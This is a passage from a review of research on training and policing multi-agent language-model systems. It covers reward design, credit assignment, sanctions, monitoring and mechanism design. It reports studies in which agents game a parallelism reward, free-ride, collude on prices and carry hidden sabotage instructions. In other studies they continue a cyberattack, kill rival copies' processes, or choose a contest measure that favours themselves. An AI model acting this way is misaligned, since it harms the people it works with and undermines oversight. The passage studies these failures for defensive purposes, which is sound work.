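The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, the finish term rewards it when they complete their subtasks, and the performance term measures the quality of the final result. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the two auxiliary terms count.

The finish term is meant to discourage the orchestrator from exploiting the parallel term. An orchestrator can raise its parallelism score by creating many subagents without dividing the task usefully, which the developers call spurious parallelism. Rewarding only finished subtasks makes this less effective, but an orchestrator could presumably still hand out trivial subtasks that are sure to finish. The developers' more thorough remedy was to reduce the weights of both terms to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counted.

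They also changed how they measure time, counting critical steps rather than total steps. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts four subagents that need 10, 10, 10 and 30 steps, the stage takes 31 critical steps. If it splits the longest job into two of 15 steps, the stage takes 16. Adding twenty idle subagents doesn't change the count. Creating subagents therefore lowers the count only if it shortens the longest job.

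On tasks that required wide searches, the finished system scored 79.0, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and took as little as a quarter of the time. These results come from the developers' own report, which does not give the schedule for lowering the weights. Zhang, who treats this reward as a model case, found no method in his collection that balances such weights automatically; developers set them by hand.

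The needless subagents appeared because a single learner found an easy way to raise a badly chosen score. The number of subagents was a stand-in for good division of labour, but as soon as training rewarded that number, it stopped reflecting how well the work was divided. Selfishness among the subagents cannot explain the result. The developers froze the subagents, so training could not favour one over another, and a superfluous subagent gained nothing from existing.

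*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It gives the planner a bonus for using few workers but multiplies that bonus by the task's success, so a failed run gains nothing from saving calls. If the bonus were simply added, a failed run with no workers would score higher than a failed run with five, and training would favour giving up after few calls. *E³-Orch* scores its orchestrator on performance, cost and the completeness of its plans.

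Subagents can game other local scores in similar ways. Zhang lists systems in which rewarding successful tool calls led to redundant calls, and rewarding individual messages led to longer ones. Some developers have responded by rewarding a tool call only if the whole task succeeds.

### A lazy partner with nothing to gain

A subagent can also stop contributing even when it has no reason to stop. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a method that trains two roles to solve mathematical problems together. One role plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the reasoning. Both use the same weights with different prompts and are rewarded only for a correct final answer, so in biological terms they are members of a clone with a shared fate.

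But the reasoning role often returned a blank reply or merely summarised the planner's message, leaving the planner to do nearly all the work. To measure a role's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that role's message and recorded how much the next message changed. The reasoning role's influence rose slightly early in training, then fell almost to zero.

The researchers traced the problem to a term in the training formula. ReMA divides the update from each run by the number of turns in the run, so that long conversations do not count for more than short ones. If one run reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the short run gets three times the weight. The researchers prove that the shorter run has the larger effect on a given turn unless the longer run's contribution, before the division, is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths.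 Runs with blank or copied replies tend to be short, so training reinforced them.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, the scores were as follows:

| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Two roles, before training | 75.0% |
| Two roles, trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| The same, with a prompt that discourages trivial replies | 75.6% |
| One agent, trained alone | 75.5% |
| Two roles, trained with the researchers' full remedy | 78.6% |

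The drop after training amounts to three problems and could be due to chance. The comparison with a single agent is stronger evidence. Across seven sets of problems, ReMA raised the two-role system's average score from 50.2% to 52.0%, but one agent trained alone reached 55.1%. Adding the second role hurt performance until the researchers changed the training, after which the pair averaged 58.4%.

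Their remedy removes the division by the number of turns, adds a reward for influencing the next step, and trains the reasoning role to discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. On a set of olympiad problems, the system scored 52.3% with the full remedy, 47.9% when the researchers kept the division, and 45.3% when they left out the reward for influence. The division is therefore one cause of laziness, but probably not the only one.

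The reward for influence is also a local metric, and a misleading message can influence the next step as much as a helpful one. This weakness is tolerable here because the reward for a correct final answer remains the main term.

Relatedness does not predict this failure. Hamilton's rule depends on how much the helper loses by helping, but the reasoning role would have lost nothing by contributing and would have shared fully in any improvement. Its interests were already identical to the planner's, so aligning them further could not have helped. Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, not conflict. Monitoring for blank replies might have reduced them, but no subagent was cheating. The fault lay in how the developers turned a shared reward into training updates.

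### How recent systems assign credit

Research on credit assignment for teams of language models is new. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveyed research up to July 2026 and found 56 core credit assignment methods for language models, only four of which were designed for several agents. Two studies from 2026 show how researchers now approach the problem.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a conversation between language models can be rerun. Its method, C3, goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes an alternative and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times. Suppose an agent could have written either of two plans, and the team reaches the right answer in three out of four reruns with the first and one out of four with the second. The first plan gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the second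 gets −0.5.

This is close to a difference reward, but C3 compares a message with other messages the agent might have written, instead of removing the agent. Chen and colleagues argue that removal distorts the comparison because later agents then read an empty message, which they would rarely or never see in normal use. Part of the difference therefore reflects their response to an unfamiliar input. The distortion is the same for every message an agent could have written at that point, so it does not change which message looks best, but it can mislead a developer comparing agents.

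A team of two small models reached 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3, 74.5% when every message in a run received the same score, and 69.3% when a separate model was trained to predict the value of each message. C3's advantage was much smaller when the models could write longer answers. It then improved on the untrained team by 2.3 percentage points across four sets of problems, compared with 1.2 points for the prediction method.

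The method also becomes less reliable as teams grow. Chen and colleagues gave the opening agent four alternative messages, reran each one four times, and checked whether two halves of the reruns ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the opening message had so little effect on the result of the longest chain; the noise in the estimates only doubled between two agents and ten. Based on their figures, it takes one or two reruns of each message for the true differences between messages to become as large as the noise in the chain of two, and about 65 in the chain of ten.

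Reruns also have to start from exactly the same situation, but returning to an earlier point in the conversation does not undo an email a subagent has sent or a change it has made to a database. Zhang's survey proves that records of what agents wrote and what reward followed may not reveal even whether an action helped or harmed. For example, if a subagent searches the web only when a website is working and otherwise relies on its memory, and its team always succeeds, the records cannot show whether either choice mattered.

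In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an orchestrator and its subagents together, using one set of weights for both roles, on research tasks that require many web searches. They object to freezing the subagents, as Kimi's developers did, because the two roles then cannot adapt to each other. But a shared reward gives every subagent the same credit or blame, even if it wrote a misleading report for a team that succeeded or found useful evidence for a team that failed.

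Their method, LEAD-RL, has a separate language model judge each subagent's report during training. The judge sees the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the evidence it collected, but not whether the team succeeded. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and uses neutral when it is unsure. The label then limits which credit the subagent can receive:

| Label | The team did better than average | The team did worse than average |
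|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Credit | Nothing |
| Neutral | Credit | Blame |
| Harmful | Nothing | Blame |

The label never adds to the reward, so a favourable label gives a subagent no reward if the team does badly. The method also scales down each subagent's update when there are many subagents, so creating more of them does not increase their total influence on training.

The researchers compared four versions of the system on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Critical steps count the longest chain of work, much as in Kimi's training:

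| Training | Correct answers | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 72.5% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Then reinforcement of the orchestrator, with frozen subagents | 70.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Then reinforcement of both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Then reinforcement of both, with LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Reinforcement with shared credit made the system slightly less accurate than imitation alone, and the share of helpful reports fell from 27% to 21%. Both results would be expected if subagents were receiving credit for work they had not done well. LEAD-RL beat imitation by one point, which could be chance on a benchmark of about 1,300 questions, so the saving in steps is the clearer result. The fall in harmful reports is less convincing, because the researchers measured it with the same kind of judgement they had used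 in training.

Freezing the subagents removed any selection among them but did not improve the team in this test. Kimi's developers, however, succeeded with frozen subagents. The two results are compatible because the systems differ in their models, tasks and rewards, though neither study isolates the reason for the different outcomes.

### Does "no elaborate control" survive?

Furusawa and Kaneko's phrase describes how cells take on different roles. Even this part of the self-organisation claim is doubtful for trained teams of language models. Kimi's orchestrator defaulted to a single agent until its developers rewarded it for creating others, and ReMA's two roles drifted towards a single role. The simulated cells specialise because identical cells compete for the same food, whereas a language model that can do the whole task by itself has no such pressure to specialise.

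*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes the system that comes closest to doing without a controller. The system has no orchestrator. Its agents bid for turns, and a rule based on Holland's bucket brigade divides the reward. An agent that bids a fraction *b* keeps 1 − *b* of the value that reaches it and passes the rest to the agent that acted before it. If three agents act in turn, each bidding a half, and the task earns a reward of 1, the last agent keeps 0.5, the middle one 0.25 and the first 0.125. Nothing assigns the agents their roles, but the designers chose the rule for dividing the reward, and no agent can opt out. Without such a rule, agents whose earlier work made a later success possible would learn nothing from it.

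So the claim fails once developers train subagents on local metrics. The systems that worked all needed some additional control, such as reruns of the team, a judge that knows the right answers, or a final test of the whole. In most cases this control is alignment by construction, not policing. A difference reward, for instance, leaves a subagent nothing to gain by grabbing, rather than detecting when it grabs. LEAD-RL is the exception, because its judge identifies harmful reports and withholds credit from the subagents that wrote them. This works like policing, except that the developers do it from outside the team and only during training.

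The rules for assigning credit have no effect after training ends, so they don't protect against a subagent that goes wrong later, for example because someone has changed its stored prompt or it has read false instructions on a web page.

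## Whether policing among AI agents works, and what it costs

Protection against a subagent that goes wrong after training has to operate while the agents work. Researchers have tested four forms of it on groups of language-model agents, and each has a counterpart in living groups:

| Form | In living groups | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by peers | Honeybee workers eat one another's eggs | Agents pay to lower an offender's score |
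| Sanctions by a central institution | A fig tree aborts fruits whose wasps did not pollinate | A regulator or court fines or suspends offenders |
| Choice of partners by reputation | A bumblebee abandons a plant with little nectar | Agents stop dealing with known cheats |
| Built-in limits | A microbe that stops cooperating also harms itself | A contract charges whoever breaks it, or the software refuses the action |

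Built-in limits come closest to alignment by construction, because nobody has to decide to punish.

Most of the experiments are economic games in which each agent has its own score and can gain at the others' expense. This makes the agents rivals, even when they are copies of one model, so the results may not hold for subagents that share a goal. But *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between how models behave in such games and how well they work together on scientific tasks.

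### How much agents free-ride

An early example is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) in which five agents harvest a shared resource for themselves and lose it if they take too much between them. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that each agent runs on its own copy of the same model. Even the best model of the time kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs.

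Newer models also free-ride. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which agents with separate stakes must together fill a pool to avoid a loss. Most models contributed less when more of the other players were Grok 4.20, which gave generously. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so mainly by stopping once the pool was full, which didn't harm the group, but GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less from the start.

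In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player gains by defecting. On a scale from 0% (all defect) to 100% (all cooperate), the groups averaged 7%. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Because the models were told to play selfishly, the result shows that current models follow that instruction competently, but it does not show that they would be selfish without it.

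Agents can also fail to help without free-riding. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise the group's total revenue and could send teammates the information they needed at no cost. Some agents still withheld or delayed it. Like the lazy reasoning role in ReMA, they gained nothing by failing to help, so fines would not address the problem.

### Punishment by peers

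The usual test of peer punishment is the public-goods game. Each of *N* players receives *e* tokens and puts *c* of them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor *α*, and the players divide it equally, so each ends the round with

*e* − *c* + *αC*/*N*

where *C* is the total contributed. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran 15 rounds of this game in groups of seven agents, with 20 tokens each and a pool that grows by 1.6. The payoffs were separate, but the prompts set no goal. A player who contributes a token gets back only 1.6/7 of it, or 0.23. In each round, agents could join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to take three from another member, or to give another member one.

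If everyone else contributes fully, a player who gives nothing gains about 15.4 tokens. Six punishment tokens cancel that gain, so each of the other six players needs to spend only one. If the offender then contributes fully, each of the six gains 4.6 tokens a round. But a player who leaves the punishing to others gains the same 4.6 tokens and keeps the one it would have spent. Punishment is therefore also a public good, and players can free-ride on it.

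Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human players in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design. Agents running o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4. All the models rewarded more than they punished, while the humans did the opposite.

The payoffs also reveal what punishment cost. Everyone received 20 further tokens for the sanctioning stage, and rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 + 0.6*c*. The actual payoffs fell short of this:

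| Model | Average contribution | Payoff if nobody had punished | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

GPT-4o's agents hardly punished and kept almost all the benefit of cooperating. Llama's agents lost about 40% of theirs. In a single run, the o3-mini agents ended with fewer than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Some of these losses may have been worthwhile, since contributions might have been lower without the threat of punishment.

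*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that agents with separate payoffs contributed slightly less when they could punish one another, and that agents who contributed more received more punishment. Among people, free-riders sometimes punish cooperators in revenge, but the agents showed almost no such pattern. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. A program converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, so misread answers may account for part of the result.

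Agents that write their own rules seem reluctant to include penalties. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents that agreed on rules by discussion hesitated to impose sanctions on their own members, whereas an outside optimiser that evolved rules for them converged on enforcement. Designers can also build in a willingness to punish. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues did this with reinforcement-learning agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021). Their agents could all see every sanction, learned from the sanctions what the group disapproved of, and had a built-in motive to punish it.

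### Regulators, courts and reputations

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared all four forms in one market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and needed two others. Ng and Shen told every agent that its only goal was its own utility and that it had no obligation to cooperate. A trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. There were no planted cheats for the first 50 rounds, but the researchers then added programmed ones until these made up 16 of 34 traders. The honest traders' average utility was as follows:

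| Mechanism | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 1,556 |
| Partner choice | Agents see reputations and choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed agreements carry a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
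| Reputation scores | Agents see reputations but keep the same partners | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims pay to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | Agents spend 1 to take 3 from an offender | 189 | 685 |

Without planted cheats, peer sanctions left traders 41% worse off than having no mechanism, and the court left them 35% worse off. Ng and Shen say peer sanctions came last because agents free-rode, leaving the punishing to others. But if agents had merely declined to punish, the market should have done about as well as one without sanctions. Either they did punish, which destroys four units of utility for every unit spent, or the possibility of punishment discouraged trade.

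Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may matter a good deal. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs given simple instructions, the honest traders did 14% better. They suggest that the saboteurs added trading partners to the market. Even so, a difference of that size between single runs leaves the order of the top few mechanisms uncertain, though the losses under the court and peer sanctions are much larger than that.

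The regulator adapts the one in *Institutional AI* (2026), which uses public rules, fines and credits to stop profit-maximising agents from colluding. In Ng and Shen's market, the regulator spread the gains most evenly but raised the total by only about 7%. It reacts to repeated cheating, but also to low production and few completed trades, so it can fine an honest trader whom others avoid.

Reputation seems to help mainly when agents can act on it by leaving a partner. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents with conflicting interests assess one another in writing, gossip, and cut ties with partners they distrusted. Cooperation lasted in all three scenarios, and cooperators formed clusters that shut out exploiters. When Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, cooperation under reputation reached only 23%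 to 32%, compared with 59% when the same players met repeatedly. Also telling agents about their partners' earlier partners made the result worse. In Ng and Shen's market, too, scores alone did worse than no mechanism, while scores combined with a choice of partners came second.

### Offenders whom punishment does not change

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all running Grok 4.20, that could work, vote, steal, fight and burn down buildings. Each had its own profile and goals. One, called Anchor, had instructions to create conflict and committed most of the crimes. Anchor is a useful stand-in for a subagent whose prompt someone has altered.

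The researchers compared punishing crimes with using software to block them. Over five runs, agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 when witnesses could prove a reported crime, and 260 when a tamper-proof record could prove it. They committed none when the software blocked every criminal action. Few victims had reported crimes, because they first had to walk to a police station. In a later study, they could report from anywhere. Witnesses then proved 42% of reports and the record proved 92%. Agents committed 154 crimes with witnesses and 118 with the record.

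Under both arrangements, offenders still gained more influence than they lost, on average. A typical intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but victims or witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even with certain proof, the expected penalty was about 0.33 × 210, or 69 points. For the expected penalty to cancel the gain from intimidation, victims or witnesses would have had to report at least 38% of cases with the record, or 78% with witnesses.

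A heavier penalty might not have changed Anchor's behavior, even though Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time, and offenders attacked the agents who reported them. When proof improved, crime fell because the other nine agents committed 11 crimes instead of 28. The prompts also told agents how certain proof was, so this warning may have mattered as much as the record itself.

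Punishment in biology works even if the offender learns nothing. When other bees destroy a honeybee worker's eggs, she leaves fewer descendants, so her behaviour becomes rarer. But a language-model agent that loses points keeps the same weights and prompt, so the penalty has an effect only if the agent responds to it or someone uses the score to decide which agents to keep. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions that avoid this weakness, such as negative rewards during training and exclusion from further interaction.

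Blocking an action in advance does not depend on how the agent responds. In every run where the software blocked all crimes, agents committed none. But the software has to cover every harmful action. In one run that allowed a small quota of each crime, agents used up their quota of intimidation and turned to punching. The software also checks only which action an agent takes, so it cannot detect when a permitted message is misleading. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the system they tested, although they registered their plans in advance and reported every run.

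### Limits that agents accept in advance

An agent can also give up the option of cheating before a deal. Tewolde and colleagues let players propose and vote on a mediator, which then acts for anyone who delegates to it, or on a contract that transfers points according to what each player does. They also simulated selection, by repeatedly increasing the share of models that scored above average:

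| Mechanism | Cooperation with an equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection for individual scores thus made groups less cooperative without a mechanism and almost fully cooperative with one. This is encouraging for open markets, where nobody can arrange for selection to act on whole groups. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models, so it could not produce a new variant that exploited the mediator.

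Contracts did less well in Ng and Shen's market. Agents completed 2,717 trades under them, compared with 12,563 without any mechanism. Each contract needed a proposal, a review and two signatures. Agents refused many contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due. Mediation took one step, cost nothing, and protected traders from all damage except that done outside the trade itself. The most effective saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. This lowered honest traders' utility by 13%. Agents could check statements about trades against the public ledger and dismiss false ones, which is a reason to base sanctions on observable harm and ignore accusations about intent.

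### Monitoring in a team with one goal

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, studied a case much closer to a composite system. Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to prepare as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen. All four shared this goal, except that in most runs one had hidden instructions to act as a Reneger, which promised to do one job and did another; a Misallocator, which took over its teammates' jobs; or a Disruptor, which left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. The other three had instructions either to point out bottlenecks (weak monitoring) or to identify the agent responsible and tell it what to do (strong monitoring).

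| Bad member | Soups with weak monitoring | Soups with strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

In a team without a bad member, strong monitoring reduced output by 37.5%, or 3.0 soups. Agents blamed each other for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. With the Disruptor present, strong monitoring increased output by 2.1 soups, so it is worthwhile only if the Disruptor is present in more than 59% of runs. The true threshold may be even higher, because a rerun with the weak prompt and the Disruptor produced 4.7 soups. As in Frank's model, policing is worthwhile only when it does less harm than the conflict it prevents, and most teams of subagents will rarely contain a saboteur.

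Detecting the bad member was also not enough for a team to recover. With weak monitoring, teams named the Disruptor in 97% of runs, but in only 31% of runs someone named it and described the problem in the same message. For the Reneger, whose broken promises were easy to spot, that figure was 61%, and those teams recovered best. Nothing the others said could change the bad member's actions, so they had to work around it to recover. In nearly half of the corrections aimed at the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan instead of giving an order.

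More suspicion can also make a team ignore good information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of this problem and of the opposite one, believing a liar. In one test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied. Claude Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the other, four agents had to make a joint decision that depended on facts only one of them knew. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A team that trusted its members less would catch more liars but also dismiss more members who were right and had information the others lacked.

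Checking need not add much computation if it applies to finished work. Anthropic had 45 agents search software for security flaws and review one another's findings, with a separate agent making the final decision. In the same parts of the code, they used about as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per flaw as agents that worked alone. This was an easy case because the agents shared one goal and a wrong finding by one did not spoil another's work.

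### Collusion and dishonest police

Agents that are supposed to check one another may cooperate against everyone else. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched one another's prices through the public listings. Mechanisms that sustain cooperation, such as contracts and reputations, could make this worse, because a cartel can also use them to punish members who lower their prices.

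Peers may also encourage misconduct instead of reporting it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned it should continue a real cyberattack because its peers were doing the same. Copies of one model are especially poor checks on each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent it checks is likely to miss some of the same errors, so the reviewer should have a different model, different information or both.

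An agent that chooses the test for settling a dispute can choose one that favours itself. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes, and in many runs one copy won by locking out the others. With copies of Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide, and the losers accepted the result. But the agent working in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral and would probably favour Rust.

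A central authority raises the same problem. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a study of corruption in a public-goods game, one player is the leader and can fine the others for contributing too little, but nobody can fine the leader. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a dishonest authority directly by dividing their ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 false accusations it had arranged against other organisations' agents. The victims filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

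The researchers then let every organisation check each action independently, and an action took effect only if all the organisations other than the agent's own approved it. The same cheating now produced no crimes and no false convictions, and no one had to trust a single enforcer. But the rule also gives each organisation a veto over the others' actions, so a dishonest one could block its rivals' legitimate work. The experiment did not test this.

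### One developer or an open market

A single developer seldom has to choose among these institutions, because it can remove the conflict. One consistent instruction would have helped the three copies fighting over a programming language more than a court. The developer can also give subagents a shared reward, limit what each can do, and retire them as a team. It has little use for a record that several organisations verify, since an honest central host worked just as well. Fines between subagents would achieve nothing unless the developer linked them to training or to decisions about which subagents to keep.

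The town and kitchen experiments suggest what a developer can do if someone alters a subagent's prompt. Refusing dangerous actions stopped Anchor when punishment did not, and it places little burden on the other agents. Monitoring every teammate closely is worthwhile only where sabotage is common or a single failure would be very damaging. Otherwise, the developer can check finished work and let the other subagents work around a faulty one.

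In an open market, nobody can set the other agents' rewards or read their prompts, so policing has to rely mostly on rules about transactions, such as mediators, enforced contracts or property rights like those in Baum's Hayek economy. Reputation helps if agents can choose their partners. Every party also needs some way to check the enforcer.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that if contracts cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter, no common mechanism can eliminate the entire loss of welfare. For example, a contract for a research report can specify the report's length and deadline but not every way it might mislead. They propose agents that give weight to others' welfare as well as their own. A developer can train its own subagents this way, but in a market it has to rely on other owners to do the same. An owner may earn more if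 its agents care only about its profits.
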